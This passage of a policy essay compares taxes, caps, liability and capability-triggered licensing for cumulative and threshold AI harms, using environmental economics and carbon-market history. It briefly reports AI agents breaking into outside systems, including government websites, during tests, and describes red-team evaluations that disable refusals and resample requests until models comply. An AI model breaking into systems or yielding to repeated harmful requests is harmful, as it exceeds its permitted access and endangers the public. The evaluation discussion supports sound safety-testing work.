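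Here d is the decay rate, r is the interest rate used to discount future harm, and g is the yearly growth in the slope of marginal damage. Slower decay, less discounting and faster growth in damage all raise the factor and strengthen the case for a cap. For carbon dioxide, Newell and Pizer used d = 0.83%, r = 5% and g = 2.5%, which gives a factor of about 25.

That is far too little to favour a cap. On their figures, the slope of the marginal cost, c, was about 184,000 times the slope of marginal damage, b. A one-year cap would do as well as a tax only if marginal damage rose about 7,300 times as steeply as they estimated. In the first year, the best cap gained $225 million over doing nothing, and the tax gained $520 million more than the cap. Over 40 years, the tax's extra gain came to $35 billion.

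The gap is so large because one year's emissions, 5 billion tons of carbon, were only about 3% of the 170 billion tons of extra carbon already in the air. Exceeding an emissions target by a tenth in one year barely changes that stock, so the marginal damage stays almost the same and a tax can be set to match it.

Their damage estimate now looks very low. They put the benefit of avoiding a ton of carbon at $9, or about $2.50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The US government's 2023 estimate, which underlies the $415 billion figure for vehicle emissions, is about $255, roughly a hundred times as high. But the choice between a tax and a cap depends on the slope of marginal damage rather than its level. Even if the slope were also a hundred times steeper, it would fall short of the 360-fold increase that a 40-year cap would need to match the tax.

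A tipping point changes the answer if it is close. Newell and Pizer suggest a tax now and a cap later when the danger is distant, and a cap now when it is imminent. In the earlier example of machine-written falsehoods, the stock was rising from 200 towards 800, with people adding 20 units a year. It would pass 500 after about 27 years. If public debate broke down at that level, a government could start with a tax and have two decades to learn how companies responded. If the breaking point were 250, the stock would pass it in under four years, and only a cap would be reliable.

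AI's stocks are also younger than carbon's. Newell and Pizer found that a tax is generally better when the best policy is to cut by less than about 40%, but this rule may fail if the stock is less than 20 times the yearly addition. In the example, the stock is 10 times the yearly addition, so a government would have to estimate the slopes, which nobody has done for falsehoods or loneliness.

In their model, errors about cost that persist from year to year add up in the stock, which favours a cap. If a cheaper language model made AI text twice as profitable, for example, it would probably stay that profitable, and a tax set beforehand would be too low every year until the legislature changed it.

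### A tax that rises with the harm

Weitzman compared a cap with a tax at one fixed rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that governments can vary the rate, as they do with income tax. They propose a schedule in which the tax on each additional unit equals the damage that unit does. A cap is then a crude schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitively high rate beyond it.

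With a rising schedule, a firm whose costs are θ higher than expected falls short of the planned cutback by only θ/(b + c) units. The schedule's advantage over a cap is s²/(2(b + c)), which is always positive. The table again uses s = 10 and c = 2.

| Slope of marginal damage, b | Fixed-rate tax compared with a cap | Rising tax compared with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +18.75 | +20 |
| 2 | 0 | +12.5 |
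| 8 | −75 | +5 |

When marginal damage rises steeply, replacing a fixed tax rate with a rising one turns a loss of 75 into a small gain. Kaplow and Shavell add that a government unsure of the damage can set the tax schedule equal to expected damage and still do better than with a cap.

They concede that their scheme works less neatly with many firms. If the damage depends on the firms' combined total, no firm can know its tax rate until all have reported. They suggest that firms could estimate the rate in advance and learn the exact figure at the end of, say, each week. That seems workable for power stations but is harder to imagine for thousands of companies whose chatbots slowly change how people write. Weitzman had anticipated the general idea and thought that ideal schedules would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand.

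The disagreement matters most near a tipping point. A government could still use a tax there if it can measure the total often and change the rate quickly. Otherwise it should set a firm limit, because a fixed-rate tax does worst in those conditions.

### What a licence adds

Taxes and caps both work on a total, so they suit harms that add up, as those from carbon emissions do. Like the separate lumps of uranium described earlier, dangerous capabilities don't add up this way.

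A cap on total training compute can fail to prevent a threshold hazard if companies can trade permits. Suppose ten companies each receive one permit for a fixed amount of compute, and a model becomes dangerous at five permits' worth. No company can build that model with its own permit, but one that buys four more can, even though the total compute allowed is unchanged. With carbon, this concentration is harmless and even useful, because it moves permits to whoever needs them most.

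*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's work, argues that tradable permits are never the most efficient choice when the benefit of controlling one thing does not depend on how much of the others a government controls. Either a fixed limit on each thing or a price does better. But the paper favours letting firms save permits for later years if the pollutant accumulates, because the accumulated amount depends little on exactly when firms use them.

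A licence sets a limit on each system. This suits threshold hazards, because Weitzman argued for a firm limit where damage rises steeply, and for these hazards it rises steeply with the capability of a single model. Weitzman also observed that pricing works badly when an activity is hard to meter but easy to check against a standard. His example is an open-pit mine, where nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Similarly, evaluators can test whether a model takes over a simulated network, but they cannot measure its danger in units that could be taxed.

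Licensing does not limit total risk, because the small risks of many licensed deployments add up. A licensing authority therefore also needs to set a limit on total risk, which is effectively a cap.

### Leaving it to the courts

Governments can also leave an activity unrestricted and make people pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

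*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how limited assets and the chance of escaping a lawsuit weaken liability. A firm weighs the cost of taking care against the damages it expects to pay. If the harm it might cause, h, exceeds its assets, y, and the probability of a lawsuit is q, it acts as if the harm were q × y. A company that could do $1 billion of damage, but has $200 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, therefore acts as if the damage were $100 million.

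For example, suppose that spending x million dollars on safety reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). The best amount to spend is about $31 million, which lowers the chance to about 3%. The company spends only $9 million, which leaves the chance at 10%.

The two kinds of hazard fail Shavell's test for liability in different places:

| Factor | Cumulative hazard | Threshold hazard |
|---|---|---|
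| Who knows more about the risk | Often a public agency, which can compare whole populations | Usually the developer, which has the model and its test results |
| Ability to pay | Good, because each contribution does little harm | Poor, because a pandemic could cost more than any company owns |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High, because the harm is scattered and hard to trace | Lower, unless an attacker used a model that anyone can download |
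| Cost of running the system | High for lawsuits, which would involve millions of small claims | Low for rules, which would cover a few developers |

The only factor that clearly favours liability for threshold hazards is that a developer knows things about its model that an inspector may miss. The prospect of paying for a disaster gives the developer a reason to act on that knowledge. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $1 trillion of harm.

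In Shavell's model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets a safety standard that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Combining the standard with liability works best unless lawsuits are a very weak threat, in which case liability adds nothing. When the two are combined, the regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskiest firms beyond it.

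A tax can cover some of the harm that liability misses. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues that liability should apply in full, because courts need only measure harm that has happened, and that a tax should cover the harm for which nobody sues. If victims sued over a fifth of the harm from an AI service, the tax would cover the expected cost of the other four-fifths. Almost nobody sues over most cumulative hazards, so the tax would cover nearly all of the harm they cause.

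### Agreeing on a limit that nobody can locate

Any rule needs people to accept it, and there is no authority to impose rules between countries. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) report an experiment on whether groups will hold back together to avoid a disaster. The experiment involved a stock with a tipping point, and the researchers did not tell participants that it related to climate.

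In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to cut emissions, and another €20 that could not buy chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying chips, members could propose a group target and pledge an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

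Ten groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips and that falling short would cost €15 each. Ten more faced a random loss of between €10 and €20. Another ten knew the loss but not the number of chips they needed, which a spinning wheel would set between 100 and 200 after they had paid. The last ten faced both kinds of uncertainty.

| What the groups knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
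|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated even when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. When everyone knows the threshold is 150 and the group is on course to buy exactly that many chips, a student who skips one €1 chip loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who buys it spends €1 and gains €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment. The ten members together gain €2 from each extra chip, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but no student gains by buying more on her own.

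Promises also became less reliable. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

Narrowing the range of possible thresholds helps only if the range becomes very narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the game with several ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 80% of groups succeeded when the threshold was known, 40% when the range was 145 to 155, and none when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

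Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a late warning could help a group avoid disaster. They had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, with a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning raised contributions and lowered the chance of disaster, and it didn't do so reliably.

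Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The pattern is still discouraging for AI, where nobody knows the tipping points of public trust or the capability at which a model could cause a catastrophe. Preventing a threshold hazard is also harder than succeeding in the game, where other members could buy extra chips to cover for someone who bought none. Ten careful laboratories can't make up for an eleventh that builds a dangerous system.

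Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the disaster. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so countries benefit from joining as long as others join. A legal limit with a penalty does something similar inside a country, because every company knows the level at which fines begin, even though scientists may not know where the danger lies.

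### The cost of using the wrong rule

Two invented cases show what happens when a government mistakes one kind of hazard for the other.

Suppose 1,000 chatbot services each cause 10,000 small harms a year. If each harm does $10 of damage, the yearly total is $100 million. The services could prevent half of these harms at a cost of $4 per harm. A tax of $10 per harm would lead them to do so, spending $20 million to prevent $50 million of damage. If the legislature instead regulates only services that cause more than 50,000 harms a year, the rule covers none of them and nothing changes.

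Suppose a company expects to make $3 billion from a model that could help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The true chance of that is 1%, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The government thinks the chance is 0.1% and charges a tax of $1 billion, so the company pays and releases the model. A tax of $10 billion would have stopped the release, but setting the tax correctly requires a good estimate of a tiny probability. A licensing authority would need to establish only that the model has the dangerous ability and lacks adequate safeguards.

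| | Cumulative hazard governed by a trigger | Threshold hazard governed by a price |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule does | Covers nobody, because no service is large enough | Collects $1 billion and lets the release go ahead |
| Who gains | The services, which avoid $20 million a year in costs | The company, which keeps $2 billion, and the treasury |
| Avoidable harm | $50 million a year | $10 billion on average; in fact either nothing or $1 trillion |
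| Net loss to society | $50 million − $20 million = $30 million a year | $10 billion − $3 billion = $7 billion on average |
| Who bears the loss | Users and the public, each losing too little to sue | Victims anywhere, including in countries that received none of the tax |
| How the mistake looks at first | No service is breaking the law | In 99 cases out of 100, the tax appears to have worked |
| Whether a later law can repair it | Yes for future harm, but the existing stock remains until it fades | No |

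## How would an emissions-style cap on AI work?

To cap an activity, a government has to choose a unit to count, set a total, hand out or sell permits that add up to that total, let firms trade them, measure what each firm does, and fine any firm that exceeds its permits. Carbon markets count tons of carbon dioxide. Most proposals to cap AI count computation, and most of their problems come from that choice.

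### Permits and trade

Suppose two firms each use 80 units of something harmful. The government caps the total at 100 units and gives each firm 50 permits, each covering one unit. Cutting a unit costs the first firm $1 and the second firm $3. If the firms can't trade permits, each cuts 30 units. If they can, the first firm cuts 60 units and sells its 30 spare permits to the second, which keeps using 80 units.

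| | First firm | Second firm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the cap | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Cost of cuts without trade | 30 × 1 = 30 | 30 × 3 = 90 | 120 |
| Use with trade | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of cuts with trade | 60 × 1 = 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Net cost if a permit sells for 2 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 | 60 |

Trade halves the cost and leaves total use at 100. Both firms gain at any price between 1 and 3. In a market with many firms like the first, competition would push the price down towards 1.

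The initial allocation of permits affects who gets the money from selling them, but not which firms make the cuts. If the government gave all 100 permits to the first firm, that firm would still use 20 and sell 80. If the government auctioned them, the money would go to the treasury.

Carbon markets often give permits away so that factories don't move to countries without a cap. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe the two usual methods. Grandfathering gives each firm a fraction of its past emissions, so heavy polluters receive the most. Benchmarking multiplies a firm's output by a standard rate of emissions. If the standard is 1.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, a mill that makes a million tons of steel gets 1.5 million permits. If it emits 2 tons per ton of steel, it has to buy another 500,000 permits, and if it emits 1 ton, it can sell 500,000.

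### The European carbon market

The European Union (EU) opened the world's largest carbon market in 2005, and it nearly failed early on because governments had issued permits before they had reliable figures on firms' emissions. When the first verified figures came out in 2006, firms turned out to hold more permits than they needed. They couldn't save the surplus for the next trading period, which began in 2008, so by late 2007 a permit was almost worthless. In the two-firm example, a cap of 170 would have had the same effect.

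The market recovered slowly. Christoph's World Economic Forum essay *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* credits the recovery to regulators, who tightened the cap after critics had declared the experiment a failure. The EU also set up a reserve that absorbs surplus permits and releases them when supply is short. The reserve has taken more than 3 billion permits out of circulation since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). In April 2026 a permit to emit a ton cost about €73, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026).

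Emissions in the sectors the EU's carbon market covers have halved since 2005. They fell by 1.3% in 2025, and the European Commission says the market is on track for a 62% cut by 2030, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The cap did not cause all of the decline, because wind and solar power became cheaper everywhere over the same years and recessions closed factories. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reported that emissions from German energy supply were at their lowest since the market opened, but that the yearly decline had slowed a lot. It also said that clean methods for heavy industry, such as hydrogen in steelmaking, were spreading too slowly.

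A cap also has to withstand pressure from the firms it restrains. In July 2026, under pressure from industry, the EU proposed changes to its carbon market that would let companies keep free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036 (CNA, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*, 2026). By November, a leaked compromise had prompted environmental groups to warn about the EU's 2040 climate target (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026).

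A second market, for buildings and road transport, opens in 2028. If the price rises above €45 a ton in 2020 prices, the reserve releases extra permits, and ministers have just doubled that release to 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Above that price, the cap loosens slightly and works more like a tax. That is sensible when damage rises gently, as it does for one year's carbon, but dangerous close to a tipping point.

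### Permits for training

Christoph proposes using the same system for the training of frontier models. He argues that computation is easier to regulate than a model's capabilities, because cloud companies already meter, log and bill it. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computation for those runs in a given period, and issue permits in units of computation. It would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating fines. Revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

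Each developer would need permits equal to the size of its run multiplied by a risk weight, which independent evaluators would set lower for developers with stronger safeguards. Suppose the cap is 100 permits and two developers each want a run of 50 units. A careful developer with a weight of 0.8 needs 40 permits, and a careless one with a weight of 1.4 needs 70. Together they need 110, so at least one has to shrink its run. If a permit costs $2 million, the lower weight would save the careless developer 50 × 0.6 × $2 million = $60 million, so it would gain by spending anything less than that on safeguards that earned it the lower weight.

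Weighting computation by risk is the best idea in the proposal because it rewards developers for being careful. But someone then has to judge how dangerous a model is and how good its safeguards are, which counting computation was meant to avoid. A developer with $60 million at stake will argue about the answer. Christoph points to banking, where regulators weight a bank's assets by risk and face the same kind of gaming. With weights, the cap also no longer fixes total computation. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the 100 permits would cover 200 units.

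The weights make a dangerous model more expensive without forbidding it, so a rich company could still buy enough permits to build one. Christoph's scheme therefore protects poorly against threshold hazards. It also does little about cumulative hazards, because a developer trains a model once, but the loneliness or falsehoods it causes depend on how many people use it afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that training compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how companies distribute models and how widely people adopt them.

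Developers could also move computation out of the cap's reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that computation at the time of use now matters more, because a model often gives better answers if it runs longer on each question. A developer short of permits could train a smaller model and let it think for longer. It could also split a large run into pieces that each fall below the regulator's definition of high-stakes, as Christoph himself warns.

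People also use the word "cap" for a limit on each system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty that would ban any AI system above a set amount of computation. A thousand systems just below the limit would be legal, so the rule would not limit the total. Limits on the computation that companies use for research raise separate questions about the pace of development.

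### Permits for use

Bornstein and Bedi would cap deployment instead of training. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies and universities compete. They fear that a cap on all computation would hurt research, and they think running models accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions. By their figures, OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day take around 10^27 operations a year, about as many as training a leading model.

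Under this scheme, a public body would give each large company free annual allowances of electrical power to use for running its models. Companies could sell what they didn't need or save it for later years, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding their allowance. A company with efficient chips and software would have allowances to spare and could earn money by selling them.

They support the scheme with a small mathematical model. A company chooses x, the number of operations it runs in a year. More operations make its answers better, with errors falling in proportion to 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each operation costs a. The company wants to maximise

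u(x) = −1/x^k − ax

One more operation reduces errors by about k/x^(k+1). The company keeps adding operations until that gain equals the cost a, which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With permits, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at price b. The full cost is then a + b, and the company stops at

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company always runs fewer operations when it has to buy permits. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for example, the company runs 10 operations without permits and 5 if a permit costs 0.03.

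A company's allowance doesn't appear in the second formula, so it doesn't affect how many operations the company runs. A company with permits for 10 operations runs 5 and sells the other 5, while a company with permits for 3 runs 5 and buys 2. The first ends up better off than it was without the scheme and the second worse off, with the break-even point at about 6.7 permits. The scheme changes the number of operations only through the permit price, so a tax of 0.03 per operation would change it by the same amount.

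In a real market, the permit price b depends on the total number of permits. If the regulator issues too many, b falls to zero and the company goes back to running 10 operations, much as European firms had no reason to cut emissions in 2007. Bornstein and Bedi fix the price in advance and don't require the number of permits bought to equal the number sold. They also model a single year and leave out saving permits. Their theorem shows that companies compute less when computation is more expensive, but the model can't establish whether a cap would keep it expensive.

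A bigger problem is that the proposal allocates allowances by benchmarking, so a company receives more as it does more computation. Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and two companies each do 1,000 units of computation. Each receives 1,000 allowances. One needs only 800 units of power and sells its 200 spare allowances to the other, which needs 1,200, so together they use 2,000. If both then double their computation, their combined allowances and power use double to 4,000. The scheme rewards efficiency but doesn't cap total power use. European regulators face the same difficulty with free permits and handle it by fixing the overall total first, which an AI scheme would also need to do.

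### Computation and harm

Unlike a ton of carbon dioxide, a unit of computation has no fixed relation to harm. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a large model uses around 8 × 10^14 operations for a question and answer of about 750 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The same amount of computation could give a child a lesson in fractions or give a voter the wrong location for their polling station.

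A cap on total computation can reduce beneficial uses and leave harmful ones unchanged. Suppose tutors use 90 units of computation, each worth 1 to them, and people spreading deception use 10 units, each worth 5 to them. The government caps the total at 90 units, a tenth less than before. The deceivers outbid the tutors for permits, the price of a permit settles at 1, and tutoring falls to 80 units while deception stays at 10.

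Risk weights can fix this in principle. If a unit of deception needed six permits, the tutors would need all 90 and would pay up to 1 for each. At a price of 0.9, a unit of deception would cost 5.4 and earn 5, so the deceivers would stop. But a regulator that could tell deception from tutoring in each conversation could forbid the deception directly. Weights are more useful for whole categories of service. A regulator might give a companion app a weight of 3 and a coding assistant a weight of 1 without reading private conversations. Nobody has measured the difference well enough to say whether 3 is right, or even whether a companion app is worse for a typical user than a coding assistant.

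The other reply is to cap only what has a proper unit, which for AI means electricity or the carbon dioxide from generating it. This works for the climate but would barely affect other harms, as a rough calculation shows. Bornstein and Bedi put the emissions from OpenAI's prompts at about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. At Europe's price of €73, permits for those emissions would cost roughly €23,000 a day, or about €9 per million prompts. Someone who wanted to send a million people a misleading message would hardly notice the charge. Long-running AI agents use far more electricity than chat does, so their owners would pay more, but the charge would still be proportional to electricity use rather than harm.

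*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests counting computation as an inexpensive first filter to pick out companies for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against using the count to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A cap on computation would go beyond filtering, because the number of permits determines how much of the activity happens.

To cap a harm like lost trust or lost skill, a government would need both a unit for measuring it and a way to determine how much of it each company caused. The government could survey people's trust in the news every year, but the results wouldn't show each company's share of any decline.

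### Borrowing from environmental law without a cap

Lawyers faced this problem with personal data before chatbots were common. In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) argues that the law treats the misuse of data as an injury to the person whose data it is, although much of the damage falls on others. Someone who sends a DNA sample to an ancestry company also reveals genetic information about her relatives. When Facebook data helped political campaigns target false advertisements in 2016, the main damage was to the election, and no single user could have sued for that.

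Ben-Shahar borrows much from environmental law but thinks cap-and-trade for data would probably fail. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits covered a known group of power stations emitting one well-defined gas, whereas almost any company can collect data, and the harm depends on which data. Trade could also defeat the purpose of the permits. If the law let one firm hold people's medical records and another their addresses, so that nobody could combine the two, a sale of permits between them would put both in the same hands.

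His first objection is weaker for AI computation because much of it runs in the data centres of a few cloud companies, although people can run smaller models on their own machines. His second objection also applies to AI, as in the earlier example of a company buying up its rivals' compute permits.

He says case-by-case permits would give regulators better information, but reviewing every service would be slow, and officials might settle for checking that users had ticked a consent box. Limits on what firms may collect would block useful discoveries, such as tracking epidemics through search records, along with harmful ones. He leans towards a small tax on data, with higher rates for bigger databases and more sensitive information. He admits that nobody can calculate the right rate, but says even a nominal tax would make firms ask whether they need the data, which they now have no reason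 to do.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) draws on environmental law to address the harms AI does to society as a whole, such as damage to elections or to equal treatment by officials. Like other harms spread across many people, these rarely lead to lawsuits. Smuha adds that people may agree to a practice because it benefits them, regardless of its effect on others.

None of the remedies she takes from environmental law requires a unit for measuring harm. Organisations whose AI systems could affect society would publish an assessment of the likely effects beforehand, and the public could comment on it. A public body would monitor AI's effects on society. Any citizen could demand information about the systems that public authorities use, and could challenge a decision that skipped these steps without proving that it harmed them personally. Europeans already have such rights over environmental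 decisions. Her proposals concentrate on government use of AI, so they would have to be extended to cover a companion app, and even a thorough assessment can be ignored.

A regulator without a unit has a few ways to limit a cumulative harm.

Regulators could tie a service's duties to its number of users, which is easy to audit. Where harm depends on total use, the biggest services usually contribute most of it. The EU's law on online platforms already works this way. However, small services below the threshold can together cause a lot of harm, especially if people move to them to avoid the rules.

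**Product standards.** Environmental law requires some plants to install the best available technology for controlling pollution, and Ben-Shahar suggests similar rules for data security. A standard for chatbots might limit how hard they press people to keep talking. Standards reduce the harm per use but not the number of uses. If a standard cut the harm of each conversation by a third but the number of conversations doubled, total harm would still rise by a third.

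**Public monitoring.** The European Environment Agency (2026) publishes data on Europe's carbon permits and emissions by country, sector and year from 2005 to 2025. No one keeps a comparable record of how chatbots affect loneliness, learning or the accuracy of what people read. Smuha concedes that such things are harder to measure than air pollution, but suggests breaking a vague interest into parts that can be scored, as existing indexes of the rule of law do. For AI this might mean yearly surveys of loneliness, school tests that pupils sit without AI, and accuracy checks on random samples of web pages.

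A regulator would need monitoring to know whether a stock is growing, and how fast, before it could set a tax or a limit. Monitoring doesn't prevent harm by itself, and it can't prove that AI caused a change. It also needs to start early. Europe's governments could correct their first emissions cap within a few years because they began verifying emissions as soon as the market opened. But a survey of loneliness that began today would have no baseline from before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

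## How would a licence triggered by capability work?

A licensing authority judges one model at a time, so it doesn't need a unit of harm or a record of everyone's contributions. It needs a trigger that determines which developers must apply, tests that can find a dangerous ability, a standard for safeguards and the power to stop a release. Capability thresholds then determine what applicants must do. The trigger and the thresholds can use different measures. For example, a law could use training compute to decide who must apply and hacking ability to decide who needs stricter safeguards.

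### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron. The training run is big enough for the law to apply, so the company notifies the authority before it starts and explains how it will protect the model from theft and keep it contained during testing. Early notice matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

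After training, independent evaluators test what Heron can do at its best. They switch off its refusals, as AISI did in its cyber tests, give it good tools and have it try to take over a simulated company network. Ten failures in ten attempts would be weak evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten about 6% of the time. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts would be much stronger evidence, since even a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail every attempt only about 5% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 an attempt, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000.

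Heron takes over the network in 31 of its 100 attempts, which is above the law's capability threshold of 5. The company can still get a licence, but it has to meet a stricter standard. It trains Heron to refuse requests for attacks, monitors accounts for signs of hacking, checks the identity of customers who want security tools, and tightens protection of the model's files. The evaluators then try to defeat these safeguards. They have to repeat their requests many times, because Angell and colleagues found that models that refuse a harmful request the first time often comply at least once in 10,000 tries.

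The authority can approve Heron, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. It might allow Heron only as a monitored online service, or let hospitals and power companies use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else gets access. The authority should apply a stricter test to an application to publish Heron as a file for anyone to download, because it could never recall the copies.

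The licence expires after a year because the threshold moves. By then, users may have found a way round Heron's refusals, outside programmers may have built tools that make it a better hacker, or the networks it could attack may have lost their security staff. The authority can suspend an online service at any time if something goes wrong.

Updates are harder to handle. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI licensing with the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons the comparison fits badly. A pill keeps the same formula for decades, while a company may alter a model every few weeks. If every change needed a new licence, the authority would receive more applications than it could process. If none did, a company could license a weak version and then improve it. One workable rule would be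 to repeat the cheap automated tests after every update and the full evaluation only when the scores rise by a set amount.

### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, and ways to enforce compliance, which could include requiring a licence to release or even train a model.

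Most of the 2024 debate was about the trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended compute as a first filter, because regulators can estimate it before training starts, but warned against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought even using it as a first filter was shortsighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

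Politicians, meanwhile, lost interest in licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a US government that had grown more worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. The idea of licensing returned in 2026, when the federal government started holding back the release of models.

### Training compute as the trigger

Compute is easy to count and known in advance, and no other trigger has both advantages. But developers keep learning to build more capable models with less of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have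 usually been too high. The 10^26 figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

A law that required a licence for each model above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. It might still have caught the strongest ones. One commenter in the thread guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10^26. Anthropic has not said which models exceeded the threshold, and its disclosure shows that outsiders can't reliably tell, so the authority would need access to the company's records.

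Lowering the line helps only for a while. The same commenter guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold. If that happened every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A line at 10^25 would miss it soon after that. That line would also cover many models well behind the frontier, whose developers would have to apply for a licence needlessly.

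A better fix is to attach the trigger to the developer. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to give the government transparency and incident reports. One such run would bring a company under the law, and if the duties also covered its smaller models, it wouldn't matter that most of them fall below the threshold.

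Compute still matters, despite Kaplan's figures. He calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with very little of it is unlikely to reach the frontier first. But the amount used to train one model is a poor measure of what that model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the later, reinforcement-learning stage of training can add a lot of ability without changing how well the model does at the first stage.

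### Measured capability as the trigger

A threshold hazard calls for a capability trigger, which applies to any model that can perform the dangerous task, whoever built it and however cheaply. It would have covered the efficient Claude models if tests had shown they had that capability, but not a huge model that could only translate poetry.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, however, so this trigger comes too late to control how a company trains the model or protects it during training. Evaluators can test unfinished versions, but the ability that triggers the licence may appear only late in training. Evaluators also find only what they look for, so they could miss that a model that is poor at taking over networks is good at manipulating the people who run them.

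The authority also needs a way to choose which models to evaluate fully. It can't evaluate every model that anyone trains, and it can't rely on developers to report abilities when doing so would cost them money. It could first screen models with a cheap automated test. Suppose that test costs $10,000 a model, a full evaluation costs $5 million, and developers release 1,000 models a year. Screening every model and fully evaluating the 20 that score highest would cost $110 million a year, compared with $5 billion for fully evaluating all of them.

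### Estimated risk as the trigger

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think that risk is the more principled basis for a decision, since it is what people care about. Capability is only one of the things that determine it. For an attack with a biological weapon, a simple estimate would be:

Yearly chance of disaster ≈ groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × chance that each of those succeeds

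Suppose five groups a year would try to cause a disaster, the safeguards stop 90% of them, and a group that gets the model's help has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of disaster is 5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 2,000. If the government will accept no more than one in 10,000, the developer must improve the safeguards until they stop 98% of the groups.

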